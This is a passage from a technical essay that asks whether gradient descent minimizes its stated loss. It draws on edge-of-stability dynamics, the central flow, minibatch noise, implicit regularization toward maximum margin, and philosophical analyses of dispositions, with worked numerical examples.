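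Both studies used the stated loss to define convergence. Sohl-Dickstein counted a run as converged if the average of its last 20 losses was below its initial loss. By definition, then, the stated loss passes a start-to-finish version of weak descent in all his converged runs. Torkamandi considered this criterion inadequate and required the average loss near the end to be below 0.4 times the initial loss, at least 0.1 lower than the early average, and steady. Torkamandi chose 0.4 partly by looking at the quality of the generated text. A run that leveled off at half its initial loss would meet Sohl-Dickstein's criterion but not Torkamandi's. Neither researcher was trying to identify the objective of training, so the circularity doesn't harm their results, but it would matter to anyone who used their maps to decide which runs to leave out of the counterfactual test.

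The border can be irregular even when training minimizes a function of one variable. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, ran gradient descent from x = 1 on x² + 0.2 cos(20πx), a parabola with ripples. For learning rates between 0 and 1.5, the border points had a dimension of about 0.996, where 1 is the maximum for points on a line. The fractal structure appeared once the ripples were strong enough to make the function non-convex. This is consistent with the toy problem, which has a convex loss and a single border point.

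Liu's results also suggest that the definition of divergence matters less when runs explode. Liu called a run divergent if its losses over 1,000 steps totaled more than 10¹⁶, and found the same dimension with thresholds from 10¹² to 10²⁰. The definition matters more for runs that oscillate or end with a loss close to where they began.

Not every part of the border is fractal. Sohl-Dickstein picked the regions in his images by hand and said this biased them. If the first layer's learning rate is very small, training reduces to linear regression, and the border there is smooth. Torkamandi's maps also show a stable region inside the chaotic border, so a researcher could avoid the problem by choosing settings well inside that region. But this would leave out many of the runs people care about, because the best settings are typically near the edge of instability, as Sohl-Dickstein points out.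 When Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned the settings of different parts of a language model separately, they also found cliffs beyond which training diverged.

### Finks and masks

Philosophers have a similar problem with dispositions such as fragility. On the simplest analysis, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes two main ways a thing can have a disposition without behaving as this analysis predicts.

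C. B. Martin came up with the first, which philosophers call a fink. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when touched by a conductor. Suppose a device cuts off a live wire's power whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire is live, but it wouldn't conduct if touched. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, notes that the device could simply be a fast circuit breaker. Mark Johnston's example is a fragile glass that doesn't break when struck because packing material protects it. He calls the packing a mask, and Alexander Bird calls such things antidotes. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, distinguishes finks from antidotes by their effect on the disposition's causal basis, meaning the properties that would produce the behavior. A fink removes the basis, while an antidote leaves it in place and interferes with the conditions it needs.

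By this standard, a diverging run looks more like a case of masking. At a step size of 0.5, the code still computes the gradient of the loss and moves against it, but each step goes too far. A fink would stop the code from following the gradient at all. This could happen if numbers grew so large that the computer could no longer calculate the gradient.

This defends the stated loss only if the step size is separate from the process, as packing material is separate from the glass it protects. If the process is gradient descent in general, the step size is separate, and a bad one can mask the process's tendency to lower the loss. But if the process is "subtract half the gradient", the step size is part of it, and in the toy problem that process tends to raise the loss.

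The same question comes up when somebody rescues a run. Suppose an engineer sees the toy problem's error go from −1 to 1.5 and cuts the step size to 0.25, so that each step leaves a quarter of the error. The run now succeeds, just as a dead wire would conduct if a device switched it on at the first touch. Lewis would say that the original process still lacked the disposition, because the engineer is outside the process. He thinks a thing's dispositions depend on its own properties and the laws of nature. If the training code made the same correction automatically, it would seem natural to count the correction as part of the process.

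An obvious repair is to say that a fragile glass breaks when struck, other things being equal. *Conditional and Habitual Analyses of Disposition Ascriptions* (Yli-Vakkuri, 2010) explains Martin's argument that this is circular. The clause has to exclude finks and antidotes, but all they seem to have in common is that they keep the behavior from matching the disposition, so we can't apply the clause unless we already understand the disposition. "Training lowers the loss, other things being equal" has the same problem if all the excluded settings have in common is that the loss doesn't fall.

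Listing the exceptions doesn't work well either. Bird considers replacing "disposed to kill when ingested" with "disposed to kill when ingested without any antidote to any poison". Dimercaprol is an antidote to arsenic but doesn't protect against cobra venom. If a patient takes dimercaprol and then dies of a cobra bite, the new disposition can't explain the death, because the patient had taken an antidote to a poison. In training, excluding every step size that ever causes divergence would leave none, because any step size, however small, makes gradient descent diverge on some sufficiently curved loss. Bird also objects that we can't know all the antidotes, and that they have nothing in common except being antidotes. The fractal borders suggest that the same may be true of the settings that make a network diverge.

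### How many conditions are enough?

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, hold that something is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases, even if not in all of them. They had in mind cases like a sturdy concrete block that shatters only if it lands on one particular corner at just the right angle. The block isn't fragile, because it survives nearly every drop. Gasparri (2021), in *Proportional dispositional predicates*, similarly holds that breaking in one relevant case is enough to make a block breakable, but not enough to make it fragile.

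On this view, we can count diverging runs without letting a few of them rule out the stated loss. A single run in which G falls is only weak evidence that training is minimizing G. And since proportions come in degrees, we can say that training descends one function more reliably than another.

We still have to decide what counts as a case. Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, imagines an object that has a 99% chance of breaking however one drops it. If a case is a type of drop, the object would not definitely break in any case, so it would count as not fragile. She therefore recommends specifying each case completely, including how the chance events turn out. In training, this means counting the seed as part of the conditions. Suppose we try 100 combinations of settings with 100 seeds each, and every combination fails with one seed. If we require a combination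 to succeed with all seeds, none passes, even though 9,900 of the 10,000 runs succeed.

Measuring the proportion is a harder problem. Infinitely many step sizes lie below 0.4 and infinitely many lie above it, and we can pair them off by matching each η with 0.16/η. Counting therefore can't tell us which group is larger, so we need a weighting. Suppose we draw step sizes for the toy problem from the range 0.001 to 1. If every value is equally likely, the stated loss falls in 40% of runs and its negative, −L, falls in the other 60%. If we give each power of ten equal weight, as people often do when they search for a good step size, the loss falls in 87% of runs and −L in 13%. The weighting determines which of the two functions looks more like the algorithm's objective, even though the algorithm is the same.

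Manley and Wasserman leave the suitable proportion of cases to context. Vetter objects that this leaves open what the proportion should be suitable for. She estimates that a typical fragile thing breaks in at least 70% of the cases in which someone drops it, but in less than 1% of all situations, since most of the time it is safe in a cupboard. Both numbers could describe the same glass, so it is hard to see what general threshold would fit. We have some idea from everyday experience which drops of a glass are normal. A similar idea of normal training runs would most obviously come from what practitioners do, and they usually choose their settings by looking at the loss.

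### Four choices of range

The double well, L = (θ² − 1)²/4, shows how much the choice of range matters. The step size is 0.1, and the actual run starts at θ = 0.8. We require a candidate to fall at every step, but we exclude runs that start at a resting point because θ never moves in them.

| Starting points | Stated loss L | Sum of slopes G |
|---|---|---|
| All | fails | fails |
| −1 to 1, standing in for normal practice | passes | fails |
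| 0.75 to 0.85, close to the actual run | passes | passes |
| An even distribution from −2 to 2 | falls throughout every run | falls throughout about 72% of runs |

Counting every variation avoids having to choose among them, but it rules out every candidate for what the training process is minimizing, because some runs diverge. A run that starts at 4.7, for example, moves to about −5.2 on its first step and then diverges. A smaller step size would prevent this, but runs that start farther out would still diverge.

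If we keep to the range of settings used in practice, the loss passes and G fails, as most people expect. G fails because it rises at first from starts like 0.1. In real training, however, the range used in practice isn't an independent standard. Mlodozeniec and colleagues, for example, searched for settings with an evolutionary method and judged them by the final loss on held-out text. A range built from such searches contains mostly settings that were kept because the loss fell.

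If we count only small changes to the actual run, we don't need to survey how other people train. Such changes can show that a candidate fitted the run by accident, but here they are too small to separate G from the loss. They are also a problem near the edge of stability, where even a tiny change can alter the outcome completely. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) proves that gradient descent is chaotic near the critical step size for some simple models.

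Using a stated probability distribution gives a number that depends on the distribution chosen. Drawing the starts evenly from −1 to 1 instead of −2 to 2 lowers the share of runs in which G falls throughout from about 72% to 44%. We still think this is the best of the four options, because other people can see the choice, dispute it and repeat the calculation with a different one. To avoid favoring the stated loss, researchers would have to fix the distribution before training and keep the diverging runs in the count.

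## Does the stated loss pass the test?

In the double well, with a step size of 0.1, the stated loss fell at every step from starting points between −1 and 1, but not from every starting point outside that range. The difference comes from how sharply the loss curves. If we know the largest curvature along a step, we can calculate which step sizes are small enough to guarantee that the loss falls.

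### When the loss must fall

Suppose that the curvature of the loss is at most β in every direction, at every point between the old parameters and the new ones. A gradient step of size η then changes the loss by at most

−η‖∇L‖² + ½βη²‖∇L‖² = −η(1 − ½ηβ)‖∇L‖²

The first term on the left is the change we would get if the slope stayed constant for the whole step. The second is the most that upward curvature can add. If η is below 2/β, the total is negative unless the gradient is zero. The loss doesn't have to be convex, and the starting point and the data matter only through β. In the toy problem the curvature along every step is 5, so the limit is 2/5, the same 0.4 we found earlier.

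The double well's curvature, 3θ² − 1, grows without limit as θ moves away from 0, so no single step size is small enough for every start. For any given start, though, some step size is small enough, because the run then stays where the loss is no higher than at the start, and the curvature has a maximum there. So the stated loss passes weak descent from every start if we choose the step size separately for each one, but not if we use one step size for all of them.

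Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, replaces the inequality with an exact formula. If d is the step and r is a weighted average of the curvature along it, then

L(new) − L(old) = −(‖d‖²/2η)(2 − ηr)

The loss therefore falls exactly when r is below 2/η. The curvature of real networks often doesn't stay below that limit, so this condition alone doesn't establish that the stated loss passes the test for training on the full gradient.

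### The edge of stability

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case, in which they trained a Vision Transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) on part of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labeled photographs. They used the full gradient and a step size of 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. The sharpness, meaning the largest curvature in any direction, rose during training and reached 200 after about 2,900 steps. The parameters then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, farther each time, and the loss rose. But the run didn't diverge. The sharpness dropped below 200, the swings shrank, and later the cycle began again. For the rest of training the sharpness hovered around 200, while the loss fluctuated over short periods and fell over long ones.

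Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. Weak descent allows temporary increases, so oscillation alone doesn't make the loss fail the test. However, the descent guarantee no longer explains why the loss falls in the long run, or even why the run doesn't diverge.

The explanation needs one more term of the Taylor series than the usual analysis. Suppose the parameters are swinging around a point θ̄ along the sharpest direction u, and are currently a distance x from it. With S for the sharpness at θ̄, the gradient at the current parameters is approximately

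∇L(θ̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(θ̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The first term is the ordinary slope at the center of the swing. The second pushes the parameters back across the center, and if S is above 2/η, each swing is larger than the last. This term changes sign when x does, so it roughly cancels over two steps. The third term contains x², which is positive on both sides of the center, so its effect accumulates. Because gradient descent subtracts η times the gradient, every step includes a small step down the slope of the sharpness, with step size ½ηx². Larger swings reduce the sharpness faster, until it falls below 2/η and the swings shrink. Cohen and colleagues credit this explanation to a 2023 paper by Damian and others.

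A two-parameter function that Berthier (2026) mentions in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* is simple enough to follow by hand:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − εy

Here ε is a small positive number. The function is a valley with its floor at x = 0, where the sharpness is y. The floor slopes gently down toward larger y, so moving down it increases the sharpness. One step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηy and adds ηε − ½ηx² to y.

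With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. Suppose ε = 0.001 and training starts from x = 0.1 and y = 21. Each step flips the sign of x and at first makes it about 10% larger. After about 35 steps, |x| reaches 1.5 and the loss has risen from 0.08 to about 22. By then the x² term is lowering y by about 0.1 per step. The sharpness falls below 20 to about 18.9, x shrinks back toward zero, and y starts rising again by 0.0001 per step.

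Litman gives a different reason for expecting curvature near 2/η. Summing the exact formula over a whole run shows that the average curvature, with each step weighted by its squared length, equals 2/η minus a correction. The correction is twice the total fall in the loss divided by the total squared length of the steps. If that total length grows without limit while the loss can fall only so far, the correction vanishes and the average approaches 2/η. This happened in runs of 4,000 steps at four step sizes, but the formula doesn't imply that the total will keep growing. In the toy problem with a step size of 0.1, the loss falls by 0.5 and the squared lengths add up to only 1/15, so the average is 20 − 15 = 5, which is the problem's actual curvature.

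### The central flow

Cohen and colleagues' main idea is to follow the average of the parameters over many swings instead of the parameters themselves. When we average the gradient above, the term with x disappears, and x² becomes the variance of the swings, σ². The averaged parameters then move according to

dθ̄/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

The remaining unknown is σ². In experiments the sharpness stays near 2/η once it gets there, so Cohen and colleagues choose the σ² that keeps it constant. By the chain rule,

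dS/dt = −η(∇S·∇L) − ½ησ²‖∇S‖²

Setting this to zero gives σ² = −2(∇S·∇L)/‖∇S‖². Putting that back into the equation of motion gives

dθ̄/dt = −η[∇L − ((∇S·∇L)/‖∇S‖²)∇S]

The subtracted part is the component of ∇L along ∇S. So the averaged run descends the stated loss, except that it leaves out any movement that would raise the sharpness past 2/η. If the sharpness is below 2/η, or if descending the loss would lower it, nothing is subtracted and the equation is ordinary gradient flow. Cohen and colleagues call the combined path the central flow. They extend it to several unstable directions at once by replacing σ² with a covariance matrix.

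The loss can't rise along this path. If α is the angle between ∇L and ∇S, then at the edge

dL/dt = −η‖∇L‖² sin²α

which is never positive. The loss falls more slowly than under gradient flow, because part of the slope is unavailable. Cohen and colleagues prove that the same holds with any number of unstable directions.

If we read the equation as descent on the stated loss with a direction removed, the objective is the same at every step size. The step size affects only the speed of training and how sharp the accessible region may be. On this reading, the stated loss passes the counterfactual test, provided that we look at averaged parameters. One could also read the equation as descent on L + ½σ²S, but σ² changes during training, so that expression is not one fixed function of the parameters.

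### What we have to average

The average loss is not the same as the loss at the averaged parameters, L(θ̄). With one unstable direction, Cohen and colleagues' formula for the average loss is L(θ̄) + σ²/η. The theorem shows that the first term can't rise, but it doesn't cover the second.

Another of Berthier's examples shows how much this can matter. It adds terms in x³ and x to the two-parameter function, which make the cycles die down:

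L(x, y) = ½(y + x)x² − ε(x + y)

With η = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, the run settles at the edge, where y is about 6.7 and x alternates between roughly 0.14 and −0.14. When y first reaches 6.7, with x still close to the valley floor, the loss is about −0.067. Once the run has settled, the swings in x add about 0.067, which brings the loss to about 0. A run that starts on the floor and settles at the edge therefore ends with a higher loss than it began with, so the stated loss fails weak descent even if we compare only the first and last values. In this example, moving down the valley always increases sharpness, so the run can't go further down once it reaches the edge. Real networks have many other directions, and their loss usually does keep falling, but the evidence for this comes from experiments, not the theorem.

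The average also has to cover enough steps. In the burst we followed by hand, y fell from 21 to 18.9, so the loss on the valley floor, −εy, rose. Averaging over pairs of steps would remove the swings in x but not this rise. Berthier distinguishes three timescales: the swings, the slower cycles in which the sharpness overshoots and drops back, and the even slower progress along the valley. The central flow averages over the swings and the cycles.

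Some newer models keep the cycles. *Edge Flow* (2026) has a separate equation for the size of the swings, so it reproduces the overshoot in the sharpness, whereas the central flow holds the sharpness at 2/η. In a test on a convolutional network, both flows matched the actual run on every measure, although they stayed closer to each other than to the run. *Rod Flow* (2026) also follows the run more closely than the central flow on a two-parameter loss. The added detail includes periods when the loss on the valley floor goes up, so a more detailed description isn't necessarily better for our purposes.

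### How far the result reaches

Cohen and colleagues derived the central flow informally and then tested it on several kinds of network. The actual run stayed close to the central flow but moved far from gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the variance of the swings and the smoothed loss curve. It was less accurate at very large step sizes and after large spikes in the loss. Errors also built up on some problems, more often with cross-entropy (a loss common in classification) than with squared error. All of this concerns training on the full gradient, which is unusual in practice.

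Berthier derives the central flow more systematically by assuming that the loss consists of a steep valley plus a slope of size ε along its floor. As ε goes to zero, gradient descent should approach the central flow. Berthier presents this as a strongly supported conjecture because the method doesn't bound the error. The method also assumes that the limiting path never goes above the sharpness limit. The simpler two-parameter function shows why some such assumption is necessary. If x is exactly 0, every step leaves it at 0, so the swings never start and y keeps climbing past 2/η.

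Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, proves a narrower result. If the step size is exactly 2 divided by the sharpness at some solution, gradient descent started close enough to that solution converges to a solution. The theorem requires a single sharpest direction, flat directions only along the surface of solutions, swings that settle into a stable pattern, and a sharpness that varies along the surface. It covers a case that the descent guarantee leaves out, but it doesn't imply that the loss falls at every step.

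### A quantity that falls while the loss oscillates

Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, asked what quantity, if any, falls at every step at the edge of stability. Their answer was φ, the sharpness of the solution that gradient flow would reach if started from the current parameters.

They proved that φ never rises in networks that simply multiply their weights together, with the loss ½(product − 1)². With two weights, a and b, we can see why. Let r = ab − 1 be the error. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, and the sharpness at a solution is a² + b². Since ab = 1 there,

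φ = √((a² − b²)² + 4)

One step of gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r². This brings the difference closer to zero as long as η|r| is below √2, so φ falls unless the error is zero or the weights already have equal size. For example, with η = 0.2, a = 3.2 and b = 0.3, the next step overshoots and the loss rises from 0.00080 to 0.00091, but φ falls from 10.3452 to 10.3445.

The general theorem covers a set of starting points that depends on the step size. From some starting points outside this set, φ rises at first, and from others training diverges. Kreisler and colleagues also tested models beyond these networks. In 100 runs of a small regression model, φ fell in about 78% of more than 70,000 steps, and the largest rise was about 0.1% of 2/η. They also trained three larger networks on at most 1,000 images and measured φ every 100 steps. It fell to about 2/η, with an occasional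 slight increase early on. These measurements support a steady decline in larger networks but can't show that φ falls at every step.

A ban on candidates that refer to a path would exclude φ as defined, but not the two-weight formula above, so the ban can't settle whether φ is admissible.

There are better reasons to doubt that φ is the objective. Under gradient flow φ stays constant, because every point on a path leads to the same solution. Its gradient is therefore always perpendicular to the gradient of the loss, so gradient descent never moves in the direction that lowers φ fastest. Training also doesn't find the solution where φ is lowest. With two weights, that solution is a = b = 1, where φ is 2, but runs where φ starts above 2/η often end with φ just below 2/η. And φ is also 2 at a = b = 5, where the network outputs 25 instead of 1, so a very bad network can have the same φ as the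 best one. φ describes a side effect of large steps well, but it doesn't explain why training fits the data.

### Minibatch noise

Random minibatches can make the loss rise even when the step size is small. Consider a model that outputs a single number θ and has two training examples, with correct answers 0 and 2. If each example contributes half its squared error, the average loss is

L(θ) = ½(θ − 1)² + ½

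At θ = 1 the loss is minimal and the full gradient is zero. But if each minibatch is one randomly drawn example, the next step moves θ to 1 + η or 1 − η, which raises the loss.

Averaging the loss over many seeds doesn't fix this. With a step size of 0.1, the average loss settles at about 0.526. It falls to that level from 2.5 if training starts at θ = 3, but rises to it from 0.5 if training starts at θ = 1. If we average the parameters instead, the distance from the mean of θ to 1 shrinks by 10% per step, and the loss at the mean never rises. The stated loss therefore passes if we average the parameters before computing it, as at the edge of stability.

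Judging noisy runs by their average position doesn't work for every loss function. If many runs start near the hilltop of the double well, some will go to −1 and others to 1. Their average position can stay near 0, where the loss is 0.25, even though the loss in each run ends up close to zero.

### A potential for noisy training

Instead of looking for a function of the parameters that falls, we can look for a function of their probability distribution. Chaudhari and Soatto did this in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles* (2017). They treat training as a continuous random process and assume that, whatever the start, the distribution settles into the same steady state. They define a temperature T as the step size divided by twice the batch size, and a potential V as −T times the logarithm of the steady-state probability. V is thus lowest where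 the parameters spend most of their time. Under one further assumption, the following quantity falls steadily:

average of V − T × entropy

Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. The further assumption is that any motion V doesn't explain just circulates, without spreading out or concentrating the distribution.

V equals the stated loss only if the noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction and at every point. Chaudhari and Soatto found the noise far from isotropic in three small networks. Its rank, the number of independent directions it has, was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of parameters. So if their theory is right, noisy training generally minimizes something other than the stated loss.

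They also claimed that V depends only on the architecture and the dataset. This would make V an excellent candidate for the counterfactual test, since it would stay the same when we changed the start, the seed, the step size or the batch size. But a model with one parameter is enough to show that the claim can't hold in general. If n(θ) is the strength of the noise at θ, solving for the steady state gives

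V(θ) = ∫ (L′(θ)/n(θ)) dθ + T ln n(θ)

Unless the noise has the same strength everywhere, the second term depends on the temperature, and therefore on the step size and batch size. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2019) also remark in *Quasi-potential as an implicit regularizer for the loss function* that V may depend on the amount of noise.

The assumption of a single steady state is doubtful for the networks where the problem arose. If a network fits every example exactly under squared error, every example's gradient is zero, so the minibatch noise is zero too. Training then stays at whichever solution it reaches, so each solution is a separate steady state.

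Even where the assumptions hold, the fall in this quantity is weak evidence about an objective. Apart from a constant, the quantity is T times a standard measure of how far the distribution is from its steady state, and that measure never increases in any memoryless random process. We could therefore construct such a quantity for a process that nobody designed to minimize anything, just as we could construct Lyapunov functions earlier.

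Chaudhari and Soatto also argue that the leftover circulating motion carries the parameters around closed loops, called limit cycles, instead of jittering them around a minimum. They trained a very small network for 100,000 passes through its data and found slow, regular components in the movement of the weights, which pure jitter would not produce. This suggests circulation but doesn't establish closed loops. They illustrate loops around a saddle point with a rotating force field they chose by hand. The gradient of a loss function can't rotate in this way, so the example is not a case of training on an actual loss.

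### The limit of small noise

Hu and colleagues avoid the dependence on temperature by letting the ratio of step size to batch size go to zero. The steady state then concentrates at the minimum of a function they call the quasi-potential. With one parameter, this function is 2∫(L′/n)dθ, twice the part of V that doesn't contain T. If the noise is isotropic and the loss has a single minimum, the quasi-potential is proportional to the stated loss, so by this measure training minimizes the stated loss.

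Otherwise the stated loss and the quasi-potential can disagree. One of Hu and colleagues' examples has two round wells of equal depth, which the stated loss ranks equally, with stronger noise along one axis than the other. Suppose the noise strengths along the two axes are 1.2 and 0.8 in the first well, and 1.8 and 0.2 in the second. The parameters escape more easily from the second well because its noise is more concentrated in one direction, so the quasi-potential favors the first. If the ratio of step size to batch size is 0.1, the theory's leading estimate is that training spends about 260 times as long in the first well as in the second.

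This result is about the very long run. With a step size of 0.1 and a batch of 100 examples, the typical time to escape even from the second well is around e^1,111, far longer than anyone could train. A real run would end in whichever well it entered first. The theory also requires some noise in every direction, and measurements by Chaudhari and Soatto make that hard to assume for real networks.

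### Losses that include the noise

More recently, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, constructed an "entropic loss" whose gradient flow approximately reproduces the finite, noisy steps of training. The main term it adds to the stated loss penalizes large minibatch gradients, more strongly at larger step sizes. When they cut an image classifier's step size after 100 passes through the training data, the gradients grew, as expected if the larger step size had been keeping them small. *Learning the identity* (2026) uses the same term to predict which solution training selects when many have the same expected loss on new data.

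The entropic loss contains the step size and depends on the batch size, so it can be a candidate only if we allow the function to change with the hyperparameters. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) proposes that noisy training minimizes the average loss minus a temperature times the entropy. The same condition applies to this function, because the temperature rises with the step size. On a bowl-shaped loss, a single temperature gives the right spread in every direction only if the noise is equally strong in all directions.

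Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, treat noise and large steps together. They follow the mean of many runs and the covariance C of the parameters across those runs. The mean descends an effective loss:

L + ½Tr(CH)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the stated loss, averaged over minibatches. The extra term is large where the runs are spread out along sharply curved directions, so it pushes the mean toward flatter regions. In the example with answers 0 and 2, the curvature is the same everywhere, so the extra term doesn't affect the mean. When the curvature varies, the mean can move uphill on the stated loss. C changes during training, so the effective loss changes too.

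These equations reproduce the central flow when there is no minibatch noise. Minibatch noise makes training unstable at a sharpness below 2/η because curvature differs from one minibatch to the next. Schmid and Murray's equations predicted the average path of small networks better than gradient flow did, but failed where the distribution of runs was far from a bell curve. That would include cases where runs split between the two sides of the double well.

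### The verdict depends on the reading

Under weak descent, the stated loss passes at every step if the algorithm uses the full gradient and small enough steps. At the edge of stability, we can expect it to fall steadily only at the time-averaged parameters, and only where the central flow is a good approximation. With minibatch noise, it passes at the average over seeds if the curvature is constant, but this isn't guaranteed for networks in general. Many real runs would still pass if we compared only the initial and final loss, because most start with a loss far above the level at which noise or oscillation matters.

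Direction match gives almost the opposite pattern. Every full-gradient step passes by construction, even when it overshoots and the loss rises. Averaging over time worsens the match because the central flow leaves out part of the gradient. The average over all possible minibatches at a given point equals the full gradient, so averaging over minibatches improves the match.

Endpoint selection can't test the stated loss when all the solutions have the same loss. A large step size η still rules out some of them, because gradient descent normally can't settle where the sharpness is above 2/η. When the losses differ slightly, noise can make the stated loss fail the test. Yang, Tang and Tu (2022), in *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions*, simulated training in a valley whose lowest point was at x = 0 and whose flattest points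 were at x = 1 and x = −1. They measured the total noise as the step size times the variation between minibatches. When the noise was below about 0.0005, training settled at the lowest point. Above that, it settled closer to the flat points, even though the loss there was up to 0.004 higher.

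## Does an implicit regularizer survive when the conditions change?

When many solutions have zero loss, the stated loss can't explain why training reaches one of them and not another. An implicit regularizer can, but one that works only for one starting point or one step size may just describe those runs. The known examples vary a lot in how robust they are. One holds from every starting point, while another changes sign when the optimizer's settings change.

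### Maximum margin

Suppose the toy network has to sort inputs into two classes instead of matching a number. Its score on the single training example is s = θ₁ + 2θ₂, a positive score is correct, and the loss is e^(−s). The loss falls as the score rises but never reaches zero, so training makes the weights grow forever. Only their direction matters for the classification, because doubling both weights doubles the score without changing its sign. So we ask which direction the weights approach, rather than where they end up.

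Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when gradient descent trains a linear classifier, the weights approach the direction with the largest margin from every starting point, on every separable dataset, and at every fixed step size below a limit that depends on the data. A dataset is separable if some choice of weights classifies every example correctly. The margin of such a choice is the lowest score of any example (counting correct scores as positive) divided by the length of the weight vector. The proof requires a loss that falls off exponentially at high scores, such as the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−s)), which is standard for two-class problems.

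This happens because an example's influence on the gradient is proportional to e^(−score). If two inputs of equal length have scores of 10 and 20, the first has about 22,000 times as much influence. Once the weights have doubled, the scores are 20 and 40, and the ratio is about 485 million. Eventually only the examples with the lowest scores, called support vectors, move the weights noticeably. The weights line up with a combination of these examples, which is the mathematical condition for the largest margin. The starting point stops mattering because the weights grow without limit while the starting point stays the same size.

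The effect of the starting point takes a very long time to fade. From (0, 0), gradient flow in the toy problem heads straight in the direction (1, 2), which has the largest margin. If it starts from (3, 0), the weights are about (5.2, 4.3) when the loss reaches one in a million, so the second weight is 0.84 times the first instead of twice. Even at a loss of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, it is only 1.88 times the first. Soudry and colleagues found that the loss shrinks like 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but the distance to the final direction typically shrinks only like 1/log t.

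They also trained a convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Between 200 and 4,000 passes through the data, the training loss fell from 0.02 to 0.00003, and the share of validation images it misclassified fell from 11.1% to 8.9%. But the loss on the validation images rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The theory predicts this, because growing weights increase the loss on the remaining mistakes even while the direction of the weights improves. The main theorem doesn't cover a network like this one, though, so the experiment only shows that something similar may be happening.

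### A different margin for each optimizer

In Soudry and colleagues' experiments, adding momentum didn't change the final direction, but switching to Adam did. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) explains how the margin depends on the optimizer. It covers steepest descent, in which the steepest direction depends on how one measures the size of a step. Measuring by ordinary length gives gradient descent. Measuring by the largest change to any parameter gives sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount. Measuring by the sum of the changes gives coordinate descent, which moves only the parameter with the steepest slope.

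In the toy problem the slopes are always in the ratio 1 to 2, so we can work out each method's final direction. The table shows this direction and three versions of the margin, which differ in what the score is divided by.

| Method | Final direction | Score ÷ length | Score ÷ largest weight | Score ÷ sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 2.12 | 3 | 1.5 |
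| Coordinate descent | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each method has the highest value in its own column, so no single margin in the table passes a test that includes a change of optimizer. We can instead define the regularizer by a rule, "the margin that belongs to the optimizer's way of measuring steps", but then it describes the update rule at least as much as it describes the task.

Tsilivis and colleagues extend the theory to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks without bias terms are an example. They prove that, in the limit of small steps, a smoothed version of the method's own margin never decreases once the summed exponential loss is below 1. So late in training, the negative of the smoothed margin passes weak descent.

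The result about endpoints is weaker. Any direction the parameters approach satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. A direction can satisfy them without having the largest margin, even among nearby directions. The starting point may therefore matter again, and in the paper's experiments with small networks, smaller initial weights led to larger final margins.

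The margin that Adam increases can change during a run. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradients, plus a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero. Tsilivis and colleagues used Adam to train two-layer networks to tell two handwritten digits apart. After the networks had fitted the data, the margin associated with sign descent rose at first. When the loss was below about 10⁻⁷, that margin began to fall and the one associated with gradient descent slowly rose. By then the gradients are so small that ε makes up most of the divisor, so Adam scales every parameter's step by nearly the same number, much as gradient descent does. Most runs would stop long before this happens, so sign descent's margin describes Adam better in practice, even though it isn't the one Adam favors in the limit.

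### The scale of the initialization

With squared error, the weights stop at a finite distance from where they started, so the starting point never becomes negligible. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) works out exactly what difference the starting point makes in one small network.

The network is linear in its inputs, but each weight is a difference of two squares, βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². All the u's and v's start at the same value α, so every weight starts at zero whatever α is. If the only training example has input (1, 2) and correct answer 2, the solutions are the points on the line β₁ + 2β₂ = 2.

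While the output is too low, gradient flow makes u₁ grow at some percentage rate. It makes u₂ grow at twice that rate, because the second input is twice as large. The v's shrink at the matching rates. By the end of training, uᵢ has grown from α to αe^(xᵢν/2) and vᵢ has shrunk to αe^(−xᵢν/2), where ν measures the total amount of growth. Therefore

βᵢ = α²(e^(xᵢν) − e^(−xᵢν)) = 2α² sinh(xᵢν)

and ν takes whatever value makes the output equal 2. Solving for it at three starting scales gives:

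| α | ν | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.394 | 0.803 |
| 0.1 | 2.28 | 0.097 | 0.952 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.010 | 0.995 |

All three solutions have zero loss. The one for α = 1 is close to (0.4, 0.8), which has the smallest sum of squares (the smallest ℓ2 norm) of any solution. The one for α = 0.01 is close to (0, 1), which has the smallest sum of absolute values (the smallest ℓ1 norm).

When the parameters start at α = 1, they need to grow only a little. Exponential growth is almost linear over such a short stretch, so the weights end up nearly proportional to the inputs. When they start at α = 0.01, u₁ grows about tenfold and u₂ about a hundredfold, and squaring them widens the gap further. The same effect explains Zhao's example, in which squared weights that started near zero ended close to (0, 0.5).

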